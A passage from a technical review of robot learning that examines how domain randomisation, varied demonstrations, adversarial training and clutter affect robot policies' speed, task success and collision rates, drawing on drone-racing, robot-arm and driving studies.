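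Randomisation does not always make a policy slower. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that a policy trained and tested without randomisation was slightly slower in simulation than the randomised one, with a similar survival rate. On the real bicycle, the unrandomised policy caused strong vibrations and immediate falls. The simulated comparison used a single training run of each policy, so the difference in speed could be due to chance.

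### Racing drones at four levels of variety

The clearest evidence on range width comes from drone racing. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained policies to fly two drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch propellers, around a figure-eight course through square gates 1.5 m wide. For each drone, they varied all the physical properties by 0, 10, 20 or 30% around measured values. They also trained a general policy across ranges wide enough to include both drones.

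The table gives averages over three real 12-second flights and crash rates over 1,000 simulated flights. A crash means hitting the ground or leaving the flight area.

| Randomisation | 3-inch: speed (m/s) | 3-inch: gates passed | 3-inch: simulated crashes | 5-inch: speed (m/s) | 5-inch: gates passed | 5-inch: simulated crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 5.7 | 0.6% | 7.3 | 9.7 | 2.0% |
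| 10% | 7.1 | 38.7 | 0.3% | 8.7 | 46.3 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 6.5 | 35.3 | 0.0% | 8.1 | 48.3 | 0.3% |
| 30% | 6.4 | 37.0 | 0.0% | 7.0 | 41.7 | 0.1% |
| General policy | 6.4 | 31.0 | 5.4% | 7.8 | 46.0 | 1.2% |

Without randomisation, the policies flew well in simulation but failed on the real course. A little randomisation fixed this, but adding more made the drones slower. Going from 10% to 30% randomisation reduced speed by about a tenth on the smaller drone and a fifth on the larger one, but it also cut the larger drone's simulated crashes from 15 per 1,000 flights to 1. These simulated flights used the drone's measured properties, so wider randomisation apparently made the policy leave more margin for error even in familiar conditions.

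The trade-off is uneven. On the larger drone, the 20% policy flew more slowly than the 10% policy, but it passed more gates and crashed less in simulation. Each row comes from one trained network per drone, though, so another training run might change the order of policies this close.

The general policy transferred to both drones, at speeds about 10% below the fastest specialised policies. Ferede and colleagues also simulated each specialised policy on the other drone, where it crashed in at least 99.8% of flights, even with 30% randomisation, because the ranges for the two drones did not overlap. But on the smaller drone, the general policy, which had the widest ranges, crashed more often than any policy specialised for that drone. The smaller drone has about half the larger one's thrust for its weight, and a policy that cannot identify which drone it is flying may command more than the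 motors can deliver.

Ferede and colleagues tried giving the policy its last few actions, its last few states, or even the drone's true physical properties, but none of these clearly improved training. Since even the true properties did not clearly help, the difficulty was probably in learning to use the information rather than in obtaining it. They suggest that longer training or different settings might change the result.

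### Letting software choose the range

He and Xu write that developers still choose ranges largely by experience. Several methods set the ranges by rule instead, and they differ in what they optimise.

| Method | What determines the range | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic domain randomisation | Performance at the edge of the current range | Reward, or successes, while the range grows |
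| LSDR | Performance across a fixed reference range | Average reward over that range |
| DORAEMON | Share of successful episodes in training | Variety, with a minimum success rate |
| SimOpt | Recordings of the real robot | Match between simulated and real motion |
| BayRn | Trials on the real robot | Reward on the real robot |

None of these methods counts collisions unless the developer builds them into the reward or the definition of success.

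Automatic domain randomisation, the method behind Akkaya and colleagues' Rubik's cube hand, usefully tests the edges of the range, but only one property at a time. It is also slow. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) note in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* that the original version spent half its training time on these edge cases, and that each test can change the range of at most one property.

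Their own method, DORAEMON, widens all the ranges together. It solves

$$\max_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathcal{H}(\nu_\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\text{success}\mid\theta,\phi)\ \ge\ \alpha.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's settings, $\nu_\phi$ is the distribution from which the software draws physical properties, and $\alpha$ is the lowest acceptable success rate. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how spread out the distribution is. If every value in a range of width $w$ is equally likely, the entropy is $\ln w$, so quadrupling the width adds about 1.39.

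Training repeats the following steps:

1. The software draws a set of physical conditions and runs one episode in each.
2. A standard reinforcement-learning method uses the episodes to improve the policy.
3. The software estimates the success rate under slightly different distributions by reweighting the same episodes. An episode counts more if its conditions would be more common under the new distribution.
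4. It chooses the most varied nearby distribution whose estimated success rate is at least $\alpha$.
5. If success has already fallen below $\alpha$, it first moves to the nearby distribution with the highest success rate, which can make the range narrower again.

Tiboni and colleagues tested the method on a real arm that had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target without knowing where the box's weight was concentrated. They randomised 17 properties and made 30 real attempts with each method.

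| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Final distance on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 15% | 13% | 8.1 cm |
| Full range from the start | 0.02% | 0% | 23.3 cm |
| LSDR | 38% | 47% | 7.4 cm |
| Automatic domain randomisation | 30% | 27% | 4.2 cm |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% | 2.7 cm |

The real-world difference between DORAEMON and LSDR, 18 successes against 14, could easily be due to chance. The failure of the full range is much clearer, as all ten policies trained on it from the start learned nothing useful. Too much variety can therefore prevent learning altogether, as well as make a robot cautious. In some simulated tasks, DORAEMON eventually reached the full range and still outperformed policies that had started there, so widening the range gradually evidently helps, probably because the policy can master easy conditions first.

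### Why a success floor is not a limit on harm

Tiboni and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 in all their experiments, so up to half of the training episodes could fail. The method treats all failures alike, so a box that stops 4 cm from the target counts the same as one that the arm knocks off the table.

The stopping robot shows how much harm this can allow. Suppose an episode succeeds if the robot stops within 0.5 m. At 2.2 m/s, it does so whenever friction is at least 0.5. If friction is drawn evenly between 0.2 and 1.0, the robot succeeds in 62.5% of episodes, well above the floor. The software could therefore accept the full range even though the robot overruns in the other 37.5%. Ordinary training might still slow the robot down, but the success floor would not require it to.

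Tiboni and colleagues chose a success rate over an average reward partly because catastrophic results in impossible conditions do not distort it. This is sensible for learning, since a few hopeless episodes should not stop the range of randomised physics from growing. But a success rate omits how bad the failures are, which is the information that matters most for safety.

They also found that DORAEMON lets performance fall as far as the definition of success allows. When they lowered the reward needed for success in a simulated hopping task, the policy's typical reward fell towards the new threshold and the range of randomised physics widened. A loose definition of success would presumably let safety margins shrink in the same way.

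A developer could count only safe successes, but with a minimum success rate of 50%, up to half of the episodes could still be dangerous. Limiting harm requires a second condition, such as allowing safety violations in at most 1% of episodes. That rate would still be an average over simulators, so it would have the weakness that SPiDR was designed to address.

Language models can now choose randomisation ranges too. He and Xu describe DrEureka, in which a language model writes both the reward and the randomisation settings and matches human-designed pipelines. They consider it an open question whether such automation extends to safety-critical choices.

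### Ranges fitted to real data

If recordings of the real robot exist, developers can fit the range to them. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse methods that choose the distribution under which the recorded movements are most probable:

$$\hat\phi=\arg\max_{\phi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[P_\xi(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\big].$$

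Each recording contains a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$ and the state $s_i'$ that followed. $P_\xi$ is the probability of that outcome in a simulator with properties $\xi$, and $p_\phi$ is a bell-shaped distribution over the properties, with an adjustable centre and width. The DROPO method works this way, and Fickinger and colleagues report that it transferred better on standard tests than drawing the properties evenly from ranges.

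They prove that, as the number of recordings grows, the fitted distribution settles on the robot's true properties and its width shrinks to zero. The proof has four main conditions:

- The real robot matches one of the simulators in the family.
- The recordings contain enough information to single out the true properties.
- The possible values have known limits, and small changes in them cause only small changes in the simulator's predictions.
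- Every distribution under consideration gives each recorded movement at least some minimum probability.

With an additional smoothness condition, convergence is certain in the mathematical sense (it happens with probability 1).

The guarantee covers the accuracy of the estimate but not harm. It also shows why fitted ranges can be risky when conditions change. If all the recordings come from a dry floor with friction 0.6, the range collapses to 0.6 with enough data, and the robot may travel at 2.4 m/s. At that speed, it needs a full metre to stop on a wet floor with friction 0.3. The fit is correct for the recorded conditions, and more recordings from the same floor would only narrow the range.

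The first condition is doubtful too, because of the reality gap. If no simulator in the family can reproduce a slipping tyre, the theorem doesn't apply, however much data the developer collects.

There is nevertheless a theoretical reason not to include every imaginable condition. Fickinger and colleagues cite an earlier upper bound on how much reward a policy trained on evenly drawn simulators can lose compared with the best policy for the real robot. With $M$ clearly distinguishable simulators and episodes of $H$ steps, the bound grows as $M^3\ln(MH)$, so doubling the number of simulators raises it at least eightfold. The actual loss may be far smaller than the bound.

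### Preparing for the worst sensor readings

Robustness can reduce ordinary performance even more sharply when training focuses on the worst case. In adversarial training, the software looks for the small change to each sensor reading that would cause the largest error, then trains the network on the changed reading:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

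Here $L$ measures the error of the network $f_\theta$ on reading $x_i$ with correct answer $y_i$. The limit $\varepsilon$ on the change $\delta$ works like a randomisation range, but the software picks the most harmful change within it instead of a random one.

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network recognises hand gestures that switch the robot on and off. After adversarial training with $\varepsilon = 1$, a change of one brightness step per pixel, it misread two gestures in seven test scenarios, the same number as after ordinary training. With $\varepsilon = 2$, a change still invisible to a person, it misread 18.

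A second network turns 541 laser distance readings into one of seven movements. Lechner and colleagues trained it never to choose a forward movement when something was within 20 cm in front of the robot. They used a method that proves the rule holds for every reading the method covers. They tried three increasingly strict versions.

| When the robot must not drive forward | Scenarios completed | Accuracy on recorded data |
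|---|---|---|
| No rule | 7 of 7 | 84.7% |
| At least three neighbouring beams detect something within 20 cm | 5 of 7 | 76.8% |
| A single beam does | 4 of 7 | 73.4% |
| A single beam does, and the other beams may read up to 4 m instead of 3 m | 0 of 7 | 53.2% |

The network without a rule performed best in practice, but specially constructed readings could make it drive towards a large object 10 cm away. The network with the strictest rule could not be made to do this, but it could not complete any scenario. With the two milder rules, the robot failed only while driving forward in situations close to those where the rule forbids it. The results count only completed scenarios, so they don't show whether these failures were collisions or needless stops.

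A year later, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) tested 456 models, including some with larger networks and improved training methods, to see whether newer techniques had solved the problem. For the person-following robot, larger networks gained a few percentage points, but none that satisfied a safety rule reached the 80% accuracy that earlier physical tests had suggested was necessary.

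The gesture results were more encouraging. The largest image model, trained with a newer method, correctly classified 89.7% of deliberately altered images and 88.9% of ordinary new ones. With ordinary training, the same model scored 20.8% and 85.9%, so making it more robust did not reduce its accuracy. But a smaller model with ordinary training reached 94.1% on the ordinary images. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the overall loss still outweighs the gain by an order of magnitude, though they expect combinations of techniques to narrow the gap.

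In their driving test, worse performance also meant less safety, because a crash meant leaving the road. The networks learned to steer from recordings made in summer and winter. Most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 simulated drives in those seasons. No network could drive safely after strong adversarial training, which exposes networks to tiny, deliberately chosen changes to pixels. Adversarial training also led to more crashes in conditions absent from the training data, especially in autumn.

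Adversarial training worked better for Queeney and Benosman, whose adversary interfered with the robot's actions. They tested the policies on robots with altered physics, which probably resembles interference with actions more closely than autumn leaves resemble altered pixels.

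## How varied demonstrations should be, and what variety does to task success

Wide randomisation ranges can slow a robot down because one policy has to cope with very different physics. Varied demonstrations cause another problem for a policy that learns by imitation. One person may steer the kitchen arm safely past the left side of the bottle and another past the right, and the policy has to copy both.

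### Left, right or straight into the bottle

Suppose that, in the same scene, half the demonstrations pass 10 cm to the left of the bottle's centre and half pass 10 cm to the right. The simplest cloned policies predict a single action, and training minimises its squared distance from the recorded ones. If the policy aims for sideways position $a$, in centimetres, its average error is

$$\tfrac12(a+10)^2+\tfrac12(a-10)^2=a^2+100.$$

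This is smallest at $a=0$, the centre of the bottle. Every demonstration was safe, yet the policy that fits them best drives into the bottle. Adding more demonstrations in the same proportions would not help.

*Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) describes this failure in a test where a robot had to push a block past an obstacle. Half of the 100 demonstrations went left and half went right, and the cloned policy pushed the block straight ahead.

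Varied motions conflict only when the policy's inputs don't show which motion to copy. If demonstrators always go left when the bottle is right of the centre line, and right when it is left of the line, the policy can learn that rule from the camera image.

Diffusion and flow policies can in principle handle such conflicts. They turn random noise into an action, so some noise values can send the robot left and others right. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four simulated navigation tasks with obstacles. Each policy planned the whole path at once from one image. An averaging policy failed every attempt. A flow policy succeeded in 100% of attempts when the demonstrations contained two routes and 99% when they contained four, but in only 47% and 41% in the two tasks with sixteen.

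The flow policy found nearly all the routes even in the hardest tasks, but it also produced many invalid paths between them. As a simplified example of why, suppose the policy gets its sideways position by multiplying a standard normal noise value by 20 cm, then limits the result to 10 cm either side of the centre. If any position within 8 cm of the centre hits the bottle, the policy collides whenever the noise is between −0.4 and 0.4, which is 31% of the time. Multiplying by 200 cm instead reduces this to 3%. The policy therefore needs to switch very abruptly between left and right as the noise changes, which is harder to learn with common training methods that favour smooth functions.

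### Policies that settle on one route

In practice, many diffusion policies avoid the conflict by keeping only one of the options. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, trained ten policies to turn a T-shaped block by 180 degrees, with clockwise and anticlockwise demonstrations equally common in every training batch. On average, each policy turned the block in the same direction in 97.6% of attempts, and that direction differed between training runs.

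Settling on one way of doing a task often does little harm to task success. When Datres and colleagues tested policies on a real surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways, the policy that averaged them never succeeded, but one that had settled on a single way succeeded in 85% of attempts. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow policies with single-prediction policies of the same architecture on 28 common benchmarks, and found that they did about equally well on most. Replacing the flow policies' random choice of action with the average of 64 sampled actions lowered success by only two to four percentage points on three tasks, which suggests that the samples did not include clearly different routes.

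One reason is that the usual benchmarks contain few conflicting demonstrations. Datres and colleagues estimate that demonstrations in LIBERO offer an average of about 1.03 distinct options per situation. Good results on LIBERO are therefore weak evidence of how a policy would handle a bottle that some demonstrators pass on the left and others on the right.

Losing a route matters more when the remaining one is blocked. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed how training pairs noise with actions, matching each recorded action to a nearby noise value instead of a random one. The less common direction for the T-shaped block then rose from 2.4% to 35% of attempts, with no loss in task performance. On some other tasks, preserving the options lowered success:

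| Task | Ordinary training | Matched noise |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a shoe (simulated) | 100% | 93% |
| Rotating a QR code (simulated) | 87% | 73% |
| Fruit onto a plate (real humanoid) | 75% | 60% |
| Can into a bin (real humanoid) | 100% | 90% |

In the QR-code task, the restored option worked in only 40% of the attempts that used it. These tests left every route open, so they measured the drawbacks of keeping alternatives but not the benefit when a route is blocked.

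A policy that keeps both routes still needs something to reject the blocked one, such as a planner that knows where the obstacles are. If noise decides between left and right, an arm with a blocked left side still goes left half the time. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) notes that a policy with only one approach may give such a planner no acceptable option. *Denoising Heat-inspired Diffusion with Insulators for Collision Free Motion Planning* (2023) describes the opposite weakness in a diffusion model that covered several goals but could not ensure that the paths to them avoided obstacles.

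### Measuring the variety of paths

*Geometric Entropy* proposes a number that developers can calculate before training to judge how much variety in motion is too much. The number covers only movement through free space, such as reaching for a cube or carrying it, because contact leaves little choice of path during a grasp or an insertion.

Two straight reaches towards cubes in different places look different in raw coordinates, although their shape is the same. The method therefore aligns the paths first:

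1. It places 50 points at equal distances along each path, which removes differences in speed.
2. It shifts the path so that it ends at the origin.
3. It rotates the path into the target's own frame, so that turning the cube makes no difference.
4. It divides by the straight-line distance from start to end, so that long and short reaches become comparable.

Each path is now a list of 150 numbers, three for each point. The software then finds the independent patterns in which the paths differ, called shape modes. One mode might be bowing to the left or right, and another might be rising early or late. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along mode $j$ and $p_j=\lambda_j/\sum_k\lambda_k$ is its share of the total, the effective dimension and the geometric entropy are

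$$d_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j\Big),\qquad H_G=\ln d_{\text{eff}}+\ln\sum_j\lambda_j.$$

The effective dimension is roughly the number of shape modes actually in use. The second term measures how far apart the paths are. This table shows worked examples for invented data sets with at most two modes.

| Variance in mode 1 | Variance in mode 2 | $d_{\text{eff}}$ | $H_G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
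| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.39 |
| 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.38 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.08 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 2.08 |

Spreading the same variance evenly over two modes adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, to the entropy. Doubling the variance in one mode adds the same amount, so two very different data sets can have the same entropy.

The measure also can't detect the conflict at the bottle. Paths that bow left and paths that bow right by the same amount differ in only one shape mode, so their effective dimension is 1. If half the paths bow 10 cm left and half bow 10 cm right, their entropy is the same as that of paths spread evenly from 17 cm left to 17 cm right, because the variances are equal. Developers still have to look at the paths to find conflicting demonstrations.

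### Where success peaks

To vary the shape of a simulated arm's motion without changing its task, the researchers made the arm pass through an extra point above the target. The point lay on a circle of radius $r$, at either a random angle or one fixed angle. The table shows the resulting entropy when the arm stacks one cube on another.

| Radius $r$ | Random angle | One fixed angle |
|---|---|---|
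| 0 | 2.90 | – |
| 0.01 | 2.92 | – |
| 0.03 | 3.02 | – |
| 0.05 | 3.18 | 2.91 |
| 0.10 | 3.67 | 3.00 |

If every demonstration takes the same wide detour, the entropy hardly rises. When the generator chooses the angle at random, it adds variety that an imitator cannot predict from the scene. The entropy settles within 50 to 100 demonstrations, so a developer can check a data set while still collecting it.

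The researchers trained diffusion policies on 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of cube stacking and of inserting a peg from the side. In both tasks, success rose with entropy at first and then fell. They attribute the rise to better coverage, because a policy trained on only one narrow path may be unable to continue after a small deviation. They attribute the fall to ambiguity, which leads the arm to take an unsuitable route or blend two incompatible ones.

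With more demonstrations, success peaked at lower entropy, even though more data might make several routes easier to learn. A larger set already covers more starting positions, so extra variety adds less, while the ambiguity remains. For $\pi_{0.5}$, which had extensive pretraining, success at stacking cubes fell almost steadily as entropy rose, with no clear benefit from variety at any level tested.

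Results on real robots were similar. Three people recorded demonstrations at five levels of variety, with 100 demonstrations per level, and the researchers trained ACT policies on them. Success at stacking cubes peaked at an entropy of about 3.3. Success at placing a toy panda in a basket and opening a drawer declined as variety increased.

The peak on the real robot is less certain than the general warning against too much variety. Each level of variety had 40 test episodes, with results averaged over three training runs. If each run had its own 40 episodes, a success rate near 50% would be uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. Even if variety had no effect, the best of the five levels would be one of the middle three 60% of the time. But the simulated results agree with the real ones, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

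The researchers summarise the pattern by saying that variety should match "task mastery", which rises with more data, easier tasks and better pretraining. The idea is plausible, but unless someone measures mastery beforehand, it could explain success rising, falling or peaking as variety increases. They suggest measuring mastery by the success rate after training on uniform demonstrations, which would make the idea testable on new tasks.

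Murooka, Motoda and colleagues (2025), in *RoboManipBaselines*, found signs that variety can both help and hurt task success. In one project, a robot generated variations around a single human demonstration, and success across several tasks rose from 36% to 82%, though the variations added data as well as variety. In separate simulated tests, success did not always rise with the number of demonstrations and sometimes fell. They think this may be because larger sets of demonstrations vary more.

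For a kitchen arm based on a pretrained model, these results favour showing one consistent way past the bottle for each bottle position. However, the tests did not block the usual route or include a safety filter that pushes the arm off its path. Huang and colleagues found varied motions useful with such a filter, so the best amount of variety may depend on whether something blocks the robot or pushes it off its path in use.

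### Varied scenes and objects

Variety in scenes and objects has a better record, probably because the changes are visible in the policy's camera image. In *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained a real arm on six tasks, including pouring and stacking. Each training environment had its own object and background and supplied 50 robot demonstrations per task. Some policies also learned from 532 videos of people cooking, filmed from the cook's point of view. The table shows average success with new objects and backgrounds.

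| Training environments | Robot demonstrations per task | Robot data only | With human videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 12.0% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 250 | 32.5% | 53.6% |
| 10 | 500 | 53.6% | 66.1% |

Adding the videos to five environments worked as well as doubling the number of environments. The first column does not isolate the effect of variety, because each new environment also added 50 demonstrations. Comparing the video collections gives better evidence. Using 28 hours of usable cooking video led to about 42% success with three environments, while 145 hours of laboratory video with less varied scenes led to 19%. Li, Prakash and colleagues conclude that scene diversity matters more than scale, although the two collections also differed in tasks and movements.

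Human videos also introduce conflicts, because a person's hand and a robot's gripper move differently even when they handle the same object. The best policy therefore used one set of components to read and produce human actions and another for robot actions. A version that used the same components for both succeeded in only 17.5% of attempts. Distinguishing human movements from robot movements seems to prevent the harmful kind of averaging.

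Changing what the camera sees can also have side effects. In *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies*, Wang (2025) varied one property of a simulated scene at a time during training, then tested the policies with each property varied. The success rates are averages over six tasks.

| Varied in the test | No extra variety in training | Camera | Light | Table texture | Table height |
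|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 25% | 77% | 24% | 28% | 16% |
| Light | 56% | 28% | 76% | 45% | 63% |
| Table texture | 12% | 8% | 16% | 75% | 18% |
| Table height | 50% | 17% | 53% | 39% | 73% |

Varying a property in training always raised success when the test varied the same property, often greatly. When training and test varied different properties, success fell in seven of the twelve combinations. Varying the camera in training, for example, halved success under changed light and cut it by two-thirds at changed table heights. Wang nevertheless writes that the properties reinforce one another. For a real robot arm trained by reinforcement learning, varying several properties together raised success at grasping a cube from 28% to 44%.

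### From one task to 144

Reinforcement learning avoids some of the trouble with conflicting demonstrations because the robot can learn which actions lead to success instead of averaging what people did. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) let $\pi_{0.5}$ practise picking up objects in simulated homes. They increased the number of tasks from 1 to 144, with each task pairing one type of object with one scene. Before this practice, the model succeeded in about 30% of attempts on the training tasks.

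The study compared three ways of learning from the robot's attempts. The simplest was to imitate the successful ones. The other two trained a critic to predict which actions would succeed. One used the critic to choose the best of 32 candidate actions, and the other used it to retrain the policy.

Practising a single task made the model worse at handling unfamiliar objects. With more tasks, the two methods that used a critic began to generalise, exceeding the starting model's success rate by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and up to 39 with new objects. Imitating successful attempts produced much smaller gains. On LIBERO, where the tasks differ more from one another, practice improved performance on the training tasks but not on new ones.

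The robot made 200 attempts at each task, so the amount of practice grew with the variety, from 200 attempts for one task to 28,800 for 144. Korniak and colleagues report that more attempts at the same tasks helped little, so the extra practice is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

A further experiment compared varying the objects with varying the scenes. Some policies were trained with a single object in up to 16 scenes, and others with different objects, each in one scene. Varying the objects raised success above the starting model's with both new objects and new scenes. Varying the scenes helped in new scenes but hardly at all with new objects, which often need a different grip, while a new scene mostly changes the background.

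Resemblance between objects also mattered. Practice with spatulas helped the robot pick up knives when it used a critic, and success with wine bottles improved mainly after the training set included soap dispensers and similar shapes. Even then, the robot picked up wine bottles in only 12% of attempts with a policy retrained using a critic, compared with 44% when it chose among the original model's candidate actions. A robot can therefore improve greatly on average and still handle some objects worse than before.

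### Rewarding variety only when the robot succeeds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Succeed*, add variety in motion during reinforcement learning instead of through demonstrations. Their method, DRIVE, collects groups of attempts at the same task from the same starting conditions. It compares what the robot observed in each attempt, allowing for differences in speed, and gives every attempt a novelty score $d_i$ equal to 1 minus its average similarity to the others. The total reward is

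$$R_i=R_i^{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\gamma^{L_i}\,y_i\,\hat d_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\hat d_i$ is the novelty score rescaled from 0 to 1 among the successes, $L_i$ is the length of the attempt, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The discount factor $\gamma$ slightly reduces the bonus for longer attempts.

Suppose three successful attempts have novelty scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and a failed one has 0.8. After rescaling, the successful attempts score 0, 0.25 and 1. The failed attempt scores 0, so it gets no bonus even though it was the most novel.

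Compared with reinforcement learning without the bonus, DRIVE raised average success in new simulated conditions by 5.3 percentage points for $\pi_0$, to 53.4%, and by 2 points for $\pi_{0.5}$, to 73.1%. On a real two-armed robot that had to ring a bell and press a stapler, success rose from 77% to 82% in ordinary conditions, and from 64% to 75% with distracting objects, a different table surface or changed light. The 64% and 75% averages each cover 300 attempts, so chance in the test episodes alone is unlikely to explain the difference, though another training run might give a different gain.

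The bonus has to reward real differences between successes. Li, Liu and colleagues tried giving all successes the same bonus, shuffling the bonuses among successes, and giving unusual failures a bonus too. None of these matched the full method overall. Successful attempts took almost the same time as before, so the robot was not simply adding detours to earn the bonus.

This seems to conflict with the decline that *Geometric Entropy* found for $\pi_{0.5}$, but the policy learns from the two kinds of variety differently. Varied demonstrations require it to imitate several solutions to the same task, whereas DRIVE rewards routes that the robot has already completed. DRIVE's largest gains on the real robot came in changed conditions, where an alternative route is more likely to be useful.

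DRIVE could still encourage dangerous variety. If the arm delivers the bowl by an unusual route and knocks over the bottle, the attempt counts as a success and may earn the largest bonus in its group. Setting $y_i$ to 1 only for safe successes would remove that incentive. Li, Liu and colleagues offer a proof that the bonus leaves the set of best policies unchanged, but such proofs usually require the bonus to cancel out by the end of an episode, and their bonus does not. Even with a valid proof, the best policies could still knock over the bottle if the task reward did not penalise it.

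### Success rates without collision rates

None of the experiments on path variety, human videos, scene changes, practice across many tasks or DRIVE reported collision rates or contact force. The obstacle tests in *Manipulate by Seeing* and by Datres and colleagues come closest to measuring safety, because hitting the obstacle spoils the attempt, but their results are also success rates.

A change in success rate in these studies therefore doesn't show that safety changed in the same direction. Suppose more varied demonstrations reduce a kitchen arm's success rate from 70% to 60%. If the arm harmlessly stops in the ten extra failures per hundred attempts, it may be no more dangerous than before. If it instead blends two routes and hits the bottle in those attempts, it is more dangerous. A rise from 60% to 70% is also ambiguous, because some of the extra deliveries might involve broken bottles.

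In most of these tests, a robot could knock something over and still succeed, whereas in LIBERO-Safety a collision rules out success. A 70% success rate in these tests is therefore compatible with any collision rate from 0 to 100%. A repeat of the *Geometric Entropy* experiment could fill much of this gap if it placed a bottle beside the cubes and recorded every contact and its force at each level of variety.

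## Conditions that training did not cover, and safeguards added to the policy

No training set contains everything a robot will meet. The fifth premise is that new conditions will resemble those the developers varied. When they don't, how much diversity helps depends on what is new. Developers can also reduce harm more directly, by making safety an explicit limit in training or by adding a program that corrects the robot's actions.

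### New combinations, values outside the range and new hazards

A new combination consists of conditions that the policy met only separately in training. Suppose the kitchen arm has practised with heavy bowls and with a bottle right behind the plate, but never with both at once. Diversity should help most here, because the policy has already learned about each part. The self-play driving policy that Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues trained on 10,000 scenes collided almost as rarely in new scenes as in familiar ones. But combinations can be dangerous when the parts interact. A heavy bowl makes the arm overshoot, which is harmless unless a bottle is close enough to hit.

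A value such as friction can also lie outside the range that training covered. The wheeled robot trained on friction between 0.2 and 1.0 keeps to 1.4 m/s. On ice with friction 0.1, it would need a metre to stop from that speed, twice the distance allowed. Diverse training helps if the policy has left some margin and the new value is not too extreme. Queeney and Benosman's randomised policies stayed safer than unrandomised ones in tests somewhat beyond their training ranges, but Ferede and colleagues' racing policies nearly always crashed on a drone well outside their training range.

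A robot that meets a new kind of hazard needs a response it was not shown in training. For example, an arm that has learned to go round bottles might have to carry a plastic bowl past a lit gas burner. The arm could pass over the flame without touching anything and still melt the bowl. Training it with more bottles and tablecloths would not teach it to avoid the flame.

Which of these cases applies depends on what the policy has learned. An oddly shaped vase is a mild change for a policy that avoids anything solid, but a new hazard for one that avoids only bottles. Wide training ranges also cover less than they seem to. If each of ten independent properties falls within its trained range 95% of the time, all ten do so only about 60% of the time.

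### Collisions in cluttered rooms

*RoboPRO* tests a two-armed robot on 80 tasks in simulated kitchens, an office and a study. Its software adds clutter by placing 6 to 15 extra objects where the arms would normally move. A collision is counted when the robot causes an object it should leave alone to shift by more than 1 cm or tilt by more than about 6 degrees, or when it presses on furniture with more than 10 newtons.

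| Policy | Collision rate, clean scenes | Collision rate, clutter | Success, clean scenes | Success, clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 15% | 45% | 60% | 47% |
| X-VLA | 9% | 39% | 50% | 40% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 12% | 32% | 70% | 61% |

Clutter raised collision rates by 20 to 30 percentage points but lowered success rates by only 9 to 13 points. Some increase in collisions was inevitable, because a clean scene has little to knock over. Collisions with furniture hardly changed. Adding six objects was enough to cause most of the increase.

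These results do not show what happens when a hazard is new, because half of the demonstrations used to train all three policies contained clutter and a planner's safe paths through it. The policies collided in a third to nearly half of the episodes even though conditions were much like those in training. Training on varied demonstrations that include a hazard may therefore still leave a robot far from safe around it.

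A second experiment comes closer to testing a new hazard. The researchers trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on different mixtures of clean and cluttered scenes, then tested each version on 12 tasks. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Training demonstrations | Success, clean scenes | Success, clutter | Safe success, clutter | Unsafe share of successes, clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 clean | 71.2% | 23.8% | 15.8% | 34% |
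| 8,000 cluttered | 66.7% | 55.4% | 38.3% | 31% |
| 4,000 of each | 77.9% | 50.2% | 36.0% | 28% |
| 8,000 of each | 78.7% | 51.3% | 33.7% | 34% |

Training on cluttered scenes more than doubled the rate of safe success in clutter compared with training on the same number of clean scenes, so the amount of data can't explain the gain. Doubling the mixed set from 8,000 to 16,000 demonstrations made almost no difference.

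The last column shows that about three in ten successes in clutter involved a collision, whether or not the policy had trained on clutter. Training on clutter evidently helped the robot finish tasks among obstacles, but there is little sign that it made successful attempts less likely to involve a collision. *RoboPRO* does not report collisions in failed attempts for this experiment, so the effect on the overall collision rate is unknown.

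New examples of a familiar hazard reduced performance much less than a hazard missing from training. When the researchers introduced unseen obstacles, unseen target objects and new surface materials, average success changed by at most one point, and collision rates changed by −1 to +5 points. This suggests that developers gain more from covering another kind of hazard than from adding examples of a kind already covered.

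### Does a pretrained model recognise danger?

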